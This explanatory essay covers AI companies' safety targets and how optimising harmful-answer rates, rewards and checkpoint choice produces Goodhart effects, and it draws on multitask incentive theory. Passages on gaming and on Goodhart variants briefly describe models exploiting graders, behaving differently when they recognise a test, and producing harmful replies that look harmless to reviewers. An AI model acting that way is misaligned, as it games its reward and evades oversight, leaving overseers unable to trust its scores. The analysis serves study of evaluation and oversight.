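# Safety targets at AI companies and how they steer model development toward what can be measured

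## What a safety target is and how it reaches a model

Safety targets are goals that AI companies set, usually as numbers, for how safely their models behave. A company might want its chatbot to refuse nearly all requests for help with a crime, require a certain test score before it releases a new model, or promise to finish a piece of safety research by a given date. Some of these commitments are public. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023. Many more targets are known only inside companies. People there train, test and select models with those numbers in mind, so the choice of number affects what the finished model does.

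### Measures, proxies and targets

A measure is a number obtained by a stated procedure. For harmful requests, the usual procedure is to collect prompts that a model should refuse, record its replies, have a person or another model judge each reply, and calculate the share in which the model helped. That share is the harmful-answer rate. A second measure, the false-refusal rate, is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses.

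Both numbers depend on the procedure as well as the model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, a family of open models, with its optional step-by-step reasoning off and then on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, turning reasoning on raised the harmful-answer rate from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training, were the same.

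A proxy is a measure used in place of something that cannot be measured directly. Nobody can observe how safe a model will be across millions of future conversations, so a score on a thousand test prompts stands in for it. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects what it is supposed to measure, and it is often in doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

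A safety target is a value or milestone on a safety measure that an organisation commits to reach or hold. When a model must meet the target before release, the target is a release threshold. A target is different from an incentive, which is a consequence, such as a bonus or a launch date, that gives a person a reason to change the measured value.

A company can use the same harmful-answer rate to learn where its model fails, to decide whether to release it, and to reward the people who worked on it. Engineers trying to learn where the model fails want the rate broken down by topic and can tolerate a rough figure. For release decisions, the rate must be measured the same way for every model. If pay depends on the rate, it should reflect something employees can influence, but employees also have a reason to prefer an easier test.

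In *Why Measure Performance?* (2003), Behn listed eight purposes that managers of public agencies have for measuring performance, among them evaluation, control, motivation and learning. He argued that no single measure is right for all eight. He also warned that almost any measure "can and will be used to evaluate" an agency, whatever the reason for collecting it. Something similar can easily happen in a software company. Engineers start calculating a rate to find bugs, a manager copies it into the launch checklist, and a year later it appears in somebody's annual goals, still calculated the same way.

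### How developers train and test a model

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. The resulting base model has had little or no training in what to refuse. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model.

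As training proceeds, developers save copies of the model. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the version that the company releases comes from among them. To compare checkpoints they run evaluations, which are fixed procedures that test a model and give a score. A careful developer also keeps some evaluations away from the people and processes that train the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes a large suite of tests for making development decisions and four held-out benchmarks to guard against overfitting to that suite. (These tests cover abilities such as mathematics and coding. They are not safety tests.)

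Developers typically alternate between training and testing a model "until results show that the model meets desired specifications", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A safety target is one such specification.

The public sees this process mainly through safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when tests produce certain results. A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model, including the model's safety results.

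### Five routes from the target to the model

A hypothetical company's current model helps with 60 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, or 6%. Management sets a target that the next model should answer fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Everyone involved is honest and wants the model to be safe.

The training data change first. The safety team reads the 60 failures, notices that many involve requests for fraudulent emails, and commissions a few thousand example refusals on that subject. The model probably gets better at refusing to help with fraud as a result. But a subject missing from the 1,000 prompts produces no failures to read, so the team commissions no examples for it.

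*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how this loop worked at Meta. Engineers added training examples in rounds while tracking the rates of harmful answers and false refusals. Some examples were adversarial, meaning that they tried to draw out a harmful reply, and others were borderline, to teach the model finer distinctions between safe and unsafe requests. The model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety examples than the one with 70 billion to reach comparable safety, so Meta used the two rates to help set the mix for each model size.

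Adding safety data does not always lower the success rate of attacks. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments that mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics problems. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples sharply reduced the success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another, safety got worse as the share of safety examples grew. The suggested explanations are noisy examples and narrow coverage, and a team that tunes the mix using a single score cannot tell which of these is the problem.

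The reward is another way in. Once the company uses reinforcement learning, somebody has to write down what earns a high score, and the obvious thing to write down looks a lot like the evaluation. Latif and colleagues published a complete example from a project to restore refusals in a small reasoning model. A judge model grades the final answer to a harmful request from 1 (a refusal, or no real help) to 5 (complete help) and grades the visible reasoning in the same way. If *a* is the grade of the answer and *t* the grade of the reasoning, the reward is

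0.75 × (5 − *a*)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − *t*)/4

For harmful requests, a clean refusal earns a reward of 1 and full help earns 0. If the model works out the entire harmful answer in its visible reasoning and then refuses, it earns 0.75. For legitimate requests, the reward rises from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully helpful reply, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. An empty reply always earns 0.

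Latif and colleagues chose the weights 0.75 and 0.25 as a simple way to emphasize the final answer. Another team could defend other weights and would probably produce a somewhat different model. They also used the same judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, in training and in the later test. If this judge overlooks a type of harm, the model would not be penalized for it in training, and it would not show up in the test either.

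Then the company has to choose a checkpoint. Latif and colleagues also evaluated the final answers of twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Five of these checkpoints show how much can depend on the choice. "Instruct" and "Think" are two lines of training from the same base model, and the "Think" line produces long reasoning.

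| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Harmful answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Suppose a company had these five candidates and a release threshold of 5% on AILuminate. Only the fine-tuned Instruct checkpoint would pass, so the company would have to release that checkpoint without the last two stages of training or train again. With the same threshold on SORRY-Bench, the final Instruct model would also pass. In the Think line, the two tests rank the checkpoints differently on safety, although the gaps are small and may be due to chance, since each model answered each prompt only once.

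Chance matters more when there are many checkpoints to choose from. A model that would answer 2.5% of all harmful prompts of the kind in the test has about a 13% probability of scoring below 2% on a random sample of 1,000. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the probability that at least one scores below 2% is about 75%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real figure would be lower, but choosing the best score still favours checkpoints that did well by chance. This is a simple instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

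The release decision comes next. Say that a week before launch, the invented company's best checkpoint answers 23 of the 1,000 prompts, or 2.3%. Reviewers reread the 23 failures and find that the grader was wrong about five, which were harmless. The corrected rate is 1.8%, and the model passes. The five corrections are right, but nobody has reread the 977 passes for failures the grader missed, because those passes weren't holding up the launch.

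The company could also leave the model unchanged and add a filter around it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for prompts and replies, cut harmful answers in English by 86% in tests. A cut of that size would have lowered the rate for the invented company's old model from 6% to below 1% without retraining. False refusals roughly doubled in Meta's tests, and a target for harmful answers alone would not measure that increase.

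Real release decisions also leave room for judgement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic decides case by case, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether its risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. Sharma worries that, across the industry, a safety team without a board behind it ends up "arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch".

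The last route is publication. The invented company ran a second evaluation using long conversations instead of single prompts, and the model gave harmful answers in 9% of them. The test is new, its grader is unproven, and the previous model has no score for comparison. These are decent reasons to leave the result out, and the system card reports only the 1.8% from the first evaluation. The omission affects later development because next year's team will have to defend the published 1.8%, with no public figure for long conversations to improve. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts as a general problem that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. This can happen without bad faith, since a company will nearly always have some reason to doubt an embarrassing test.

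### Exploited rewards, staff effort and selective reporting

Gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. People use the word loosely for three situations with different causes and remedies.

A model can exploit its reward. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If a grader passes every reply that opens with an apology, training may produce a model that apologises and then helps. No employee chose this outcome, and staff may be slow to notice it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often find loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. Reading the model's replies can expose the problem, and a better grader or reward can fix it.

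Staff working toward a number is a separate issue. The team that read 60 failures and commissioned examples about fraud was doing this. Whether it was gaming the number depends on how the model now handles requests the team never looked at. If the model refuses those more reliably too, the improvement is real. A held-out evaluation can settle this, at least for the kinds of request it contains.

Selective reporting doesn't change the model or its scores. The 9% on long conversations is the same whether or not the system card includes it. A better grader wouldn't fix selective reporting, and neither would a held-out evaluation if the company can omit the result. An outsider needs a list of every evaluation the company ran.

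### What outsiders can see

Safety frameworks are the easiest part to examine. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Few resemble the 2% target. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but most of the others do not. California's law SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it.

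It is uncertain how much a framework reveals about a company's practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers concede that a company would score too low if its practices were better than its documents, or too high if it didn't keep its commitments, and that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. In one publicly visible failure to follow through, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

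System cards add results for particular models, but outsiders often cannot reproduce them. Meta acknowledged in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its safety benchmarks were internal and that nobody else could replicate the numbers. A few companies also publish goals for their safety work. Anthropic does this and posts an update when it meets or replaces a goal.

AI companies mostly keep team goals and the criteria for bonuses and promotion private. When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, it discloses a little about executive pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that Amodei's pay was mostly stock and options, and that some of the new shares promised to him and the company's president depend on their staying and others on the listing itself. Readers can infer little from this about what an engineer on a safety team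 has to achieve to get a good review.

Rejected checkpoints are just as hard to see. Latif and colleagues could compare the stages of Olmo 3 because its developer had released them, which is unusual. A reader who finds 1.8% in a closed model's system card cannot tell whether the company tested only that checkpoint or chose the best of forty.

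## Why a measure becomes less reliable when it is optimised

Choosing the best-scoring of many checkpoints favours those that did well by chance. A score can also stop reflecting safety for reasons unrelated to chance, and people tend to call all of them Goodhart's law. The law has three well-known wordings that make rather different claims.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, gave the original version of Goodhart's law in a paper on British monetary policy from a July 1975 conference in Sydney (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990). He wrote that a pattern seen in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities, not flukes in the data, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions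 of the time. A central bank might notice that one kind of deposit rises and falls with spending, and restrict those deposits to slow spending. But financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset (McIntyre, 2000), and then the old relationship fails.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators in a 1979 essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011). The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the very work it was meant to track. For example, some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers corrupted the number by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They also corrupted the justice system itself by helping burglars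 get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some the burglars hadn't committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997) by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities.

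Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. In AI, a test score that tracked safety across past models may not track it in a model trained to score well. In Campbell's version, the loss of reliability is a matter of degree, and the work itself may also get worse, for example when a safety team drops a useful investigation because it won't improve the number. Strathern's version is all or nothing, which is too strong if taken literally, since a harmful-answer rate does not become worthless on the day management sets a 2% target for it. None of the three explains how a measure loses its reliability, or how quickly.

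### Four ways for a score and safety to separate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the score into a range where the relationship observed earlier no longer holds. The relationship may only ever have been an approximation, or it may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose a grader has learned from ordinary replies that warnings are a sign of a safer reply, which is roughly true of replies with up to three warnings. Training against that grader rewards warnings, and eventually the model writes complete instructions for a crime with twenty warnings around them. The grader, whose training data contained nothing like this, passes the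 reply.

The causal variant occurs when a developer changes something that is correlated with safety but does not cause it. Suppose a company's safer models explain their refusals at greater length, because careful safety training causes both. The company then instructs its next model to explain every refusal at length. If the evaluation gives credit for explanations, the score goes up, but the model helps with just as many crimes as before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. The pupils are not necessarily worse off, but more of this training may do little for them.

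In adversarial cases, another party with different goals reacts to the measure. If a company publishes the list of topics in its fraud evaluation, people who want help with fraud can switch to topics that aren't on it. The rate of harmful answers then rises in real use but stays the same on the test. Lenders have a similar problem when applicants alter the data that a credit-scoring algorithm uses. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) finds that statisticians who ignore the costs of such manipulation design their models badly from society's point of view, and that averaging several models reduces those costs. The other party can also be employees, if their pay depends on the score, or the model itself, if it recognises a test and behaves differently there.

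### The best of twenty checkpoints

In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable because every inexact measure has some error. It is the easiest of the four variants to calculate.

Suppose a training run produces twenty checkpoints. Each has a true safety *G*, which nobody can observe, and a score *M* = *G* + *E*, where *E* is the evaluation's error. A higher *G* means a safer model. *G* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

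Variances of independent quantities add, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the best score averages 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.64.

For the true safety of the winning checkpoint, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a convenient identity. If *G* and *E* are independent and normal with mean 0, a checkpoint that scores *m* has an expected true safety of

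*m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*))

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner's score is, on average, half true safety and half error, about 1.32 each. A company that believed the score would think the checkpoint was twice as far above average as it is. The company still does much better than it would by choosing at random, which gives an average of 0. With a perfect evaluation, the average would be 1.87.

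If the company tests the winner again, the result depends on where the error came from. With new prompts and an independent error, the second score averages 1.32. The score drops even though the model has not got worse and the first test did not leak into training. But if the error came from a blind spot in the grader, the same grader will repeat it, and the second score will be close to 2.64.

A larger error makes things worse, in a slightly perverse way:

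| Standard deviation of the error | Average best score | Real share of the score | Average true safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 80% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 50% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 5.91 | 10% | 0.59 |

As the evaluation gets noisier, the highest score rises and the true safety of the model that gets it falls. A company that replaced a good evaluation with a poor one could report a higher score for a less safe model.

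Choosing from more checkpoints still gives the company a safer one on average, even though the company overestimates its safety by more than before. With 200 checkpoints and an error of standard deviation 1, the highest score averages 3.88, while the true safety of the checkpoint with that score averages 1.94.

### Why the tail of the error matters

That last result depends on the errors being normally distributed. A normal distribution has a light tail, so very large values are extremely rare. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. With a heavy tail, enormous errors are still unusual, but an extensive search will find them.

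As a rough example, suppose the evaluation measures true safety exactly for 99 checkpoints in 100. The other one triggers a flaw in the grader that adds a huge bonus to its score, and the size of these bonuses varies far more than true safety does. Whether a checkpoint triggers the flaw is unrelated to its true safety. Among twenty checkpoints, there is an 82% chance that none triggers the flaw, and then the company picks the safest, whose true safety averages 1.87. Otherwise the company picks the checkpoint with the largest bonus, whose true safety averages 0. Overall, the chosen checkpoint's true safety averages about 1.53.

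With 200 checkpoints, the chance that none has the flaw is only 13%, and the winner's true safety averages 0.37. With 1,000, that average is practically 0. The company would have done best to stop after about twenty. If the flaw were more common in the less safe checkpoints, a long enough search would do worse than choosing at random.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results about how optimising a measure affects the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and long tails make the strong form more likely.

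Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They model optimisation as keeping only those cases where *M* is above a threshold *m*, and then raising *m* without limit. If *G* and *E* are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average goal among the cases that remain approaches

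*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 this is *m*/2, as in the checkpoint example. The goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, but the correlation between *M* and *G* among the remaining cases shrinks towards zero. If a company compared only its highest-scoring models, the score would hardly predict which was safest, even though those models would be safer on average than the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law.

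If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, while the goal is light-tailed, the goal stops improving because a very high score almost certainly comes from a very large error. When both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal is heavy-tailed, an extreme score may reflect an extreme success.

Dependence between the error and the goal can be worse than a heavy tail alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low. As the threshold *m* rises, the average goal falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now describes the error's tail, with a larger *b* meaning a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter if *b* is 3, and to an eighth if *b* is 4. The lighter tail does more damage in this example, so it is only a rule of thumb that heavy tails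 are bad.

Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 in the formula for the normal case, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each one-point rise in the score. However, such a score is negatively correlated with safety even before it is optimised, and a company that had checked its evaluation against any better measure would probably have noticed.

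These theorems apply to scores with no upper limit. A harmful-answer rate cannot fall below 0%, so its error cannot be infinite. For such a rate, the practical question is how many of the models at or near 0% got there by being safe and how many through a flaw in the test. The scores used as rewards in training often have no such limit, and researchers have studied them more closely.

### Over-optimising a reward model

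A reward model predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a developer optimises a language model too much against a reward model. They needed far more preference judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

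They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To express how far each method had moved the replies away from those of the original model, they used a quantity called the KL divergence, measured in nats. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.6 nats when *n* is 4 and about 10 when *n* is 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward *R* followed these curves:

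- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score kept rising past the peak, so someone watching only the proxy would not have seen the decline.

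One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of ten replies, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado. The proxy score had gone up from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold reward had gone down from 0.48 to −0.34. (Single questions are erratic. At 30,000 replies the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge.)

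Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. They attribute the shortfall in α to regressional effects, which slow the gold reward's growth but cannot reverse it under the normal model. They think the eventual fall, governed by β, comes mainly from extremal effects, as the optimised replies become less like those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to prevent over-optimisation, worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

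These experiments used GPT-3 series models, which are very weak by present standards, so the particular constants are of historical interest, but the shape of the curve has held up in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model to exploit, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, they found that the reinforcement learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve. They also tried correcting for length, since models often learn that longer replies win, but this did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

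In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though with noisy labels the logarithm without the square root sometimes fitted about as well.

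Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the data, it would grow by only about 40%. The result also gives developers a rule for how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, since a larger divergence risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking from a series of normal draws with noisy feedback, which is nearly the same as the problem of the twenty checkpoints. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

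### Does a target always corrupt its measure?

The general argument that a target corrupts its measure has four premises.

1. The score is not the same thing as safety. This is hard to dispute. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that human preferences are vague and depend on context, so nobody can write them down completely as a formula. Even a perfect formula would leave errors from limited data and imperfect training.
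2. A target gives a company both a reason and an occasion to raise the score, by changing the training data, the reward or the choice of checkpoint.
3. Some of the changes that raise the score do not improve safety. The grader's blind spots and lucky draws of prompts are examples.
4. Whatever does the optimising responds to the score alone, and so cannot distinguish these changes from real improvements.

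It follows that a model selected or trained for its score will tend to be less safe than the score suggests, but the model need not become less safe than it was. In the normal case with 200 checkpoints, all four premises are true and the score is inflated by 1.94, yet the company still ends up with a much safer model than it would have had with no evaluation.

The conclusion that optimisation eventually does harm requires two more assumptions. Extreme scores must come mostly from error that is associated with low safety, and the company must keep optimising after this begins. Maier and colleagues argue that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and the error can grow in any of them. Since nobody can write down the true goal, the tail of the error distribution and the point at which optimisation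 starts to do harm can't be worked out in advance. They therefore want a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

The point about unconstrained behaviour seems right for long reinforcement learning runs, where the model can move far from anything in the grader's training data. It applies much less to a choice among twenty similar checkpoints. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and the theorems behind the argument cover only certain families of distributions.

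Optimising a proxy has also worked in plenty of cases. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law describes WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Using a reward model to choose the best of just four answers significantly increased how often people preferred the result, and the best-of-64 version beat one trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the proxy and the gold reward also rise together at first.

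These successes share features that suggest when a safety target is likely to help. The score has to track safety among the models the company is choosing between, which is a stricter requirement than tracking it across all past models. The score's error should be small compared with the real differences in safety between those models, and no easy trick should earn an extremely high score. The company should raise the score by doing things that cause safety, such as training on a wider range of harmful requests, and people who want the model to misbehave should have little influence over what the test contains. Finally, somebody has to check the model against a better measure from time to time and be willing to stop optimising the score.

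Regular checks partly address the worry that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. A company could similarly notice the true objective levelling off by periodically sending a sample of replies to expert reviewers. It can also retrain the proxy on new replies during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into *k* stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. This offsets some of the extremal losses but none of the regressional ones.

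Gao and colleagues had a gold reward that was correct by definition, but no company has one for safety. Expert reviewers are slower than an automatic grader and usually better, but their ratings are still a proxy for safety. If a model learns to write harmful replies that look harmless to experts, the experts' ratings will rise along with the automatic grader's score.

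## How goals and pay direct what staff work on

Safety scores influence what employees work on as well as how models behave, and employees' time is limited. An engineer who spends a week lowering the harmful-answer rate from 2.3% to 1.8% doesn't spend that week reading strange conversations to look for problems nobody has identified yet. Economists have a standard model of this trade-off, though management researchers have argued for decades about how much it matters in practice.

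### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Simpler models treat effort as a single quantity, so the employer's problem is to get more of it without making pay too risky. When a job has several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides effort among them.

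In the two-task version, the employee puts some effort into task 1, which the employer can measure, and some into task 2, which it cannot. The work has a value *B* to the employer and a personal cost *C* to the employee. This cost is lowest at some positive amount of work, because most people would rather do something than nothing. The employer sees a measure of task 1 with a random error of variance σ², and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus α per unit of the measure. The employee picks the efforts that suit them best given α, and the employer chooses α knowing this. The best bonus is

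α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how fast extra effort on each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of that task. *C*₁₂ is how fast extra effort on one task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of the other.

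The denominator makes the best bonus smaller when the measure is noisier, which was already a familiar result. The numerator contains the multitask effect. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, so the numerator is the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the unmeasured one. If the loss is larger than the gain, the best bonus is negative. If the two tasks make each other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for task 1 alone.

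The effect can be severe. Suppose, for example, that an employee at an AI company willingly gives 40 hours a week to safety and doesn't mind how they are divided. Some hours go to an evaluation that the company scores, and the rest to unmeasured work such as investigating odd failures. The value produced is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each.

| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
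|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 35 | 5 | 13.2 |
| 39 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the employee has no reason to refuse a manager who asks for an even split, and the value is 20. If the company adds a bonus of one dollar per measured hour, moving an hour to the measured task earns the employee a dollar and takes no extra effort, so all 40 hours move and the value falls to zero. A bonus of a hundred dollars would have the same effect. The formula also gives a bonus of zero. At the even split, an extra hour of either kind is worth 0.5 and each measured hour displaces one unmeasured hour, so the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom prove more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and the employee cares only about total effort, the best linear contract is a fixed salary, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk.

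This result depends heavily on the employee's indifference. If the employee wants to do the job properly, a modest bonus might move only five hours, and a split of 25 and 15 still produces 19.4. If the bonus also brings in four extra hours of measured work, the value rises to 20.9, a gain for the company. The result also requires both kinds of work to be essential. If the value were just the average of the two numbers, every division of 40 hours would produce 20. The example also assumes that nobody notices the unmeasured work, but a real manager might read the employee's notes and remember them when considering a promotion.

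The result also depends on starting from an even split of hours. Researchers who enjoy open-ended puzzles might spend 36 hours on them and four on dull but necessary tests, for a value of only 12. A target that moved ten hours to the tests would raise the value to 19.1.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs as well as the pay. An employer can give measurable tasks to staff with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to staff on fixed salaries. At an AI company, one team could run the release evaluations while another looked for failures that the evaluations miss. But the managers who set the second team's budget may have measured goals of their own.

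### Do goals do more harm than good?

The management scholar Steven Kerr had described the same pattern without mathematics in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). He wrote that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Doctors lean towards unnecessary treatment because they risk a lawsuit if they declare a sick patient healthy, but rarely suffer for treating a healthy one. Kerr blamed a fascination with objective criteria, too much attention to visible behaviour, hypocrisy, and a preference for what seems fair over what works.

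Holmström and Milgrom model an employer who understands exactly what the contract rewards. Kerr describes organisations that often don't, which seems closer to how a bug-finding measure ends up in somebody's annual goals. But Kerr relied mostly on examples chosen to fit his argument, so he showed that organisations sometimes reward one thing while hoping for another, not how common this is.

Goals can direct attention without any money attached. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez and three other business-school researchers, argued that managers prescribe goals too freely and underestimate the side effects, which include neglect of everything outside the goal, excessive risk-taking and cheating. One of their examples was the Pinto, which Ford wanted to develop quickly, with a weight under 2,000 pounds and a price under $2,000. The finished car could catch fire when hit from behind.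 They also cited an experiment in which people made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. Participants who missed a specific goal, particularly by a little, were more likely to overstate their results than those told to do their best.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They pointed to hundreds of studies in which specific, difficult goals produced better performance than vague encouragement. They argued that the critics had relied on anecdotes and cited research selectively, and that the disasters came from badly chosen goals, which they said the theory had always warned against.

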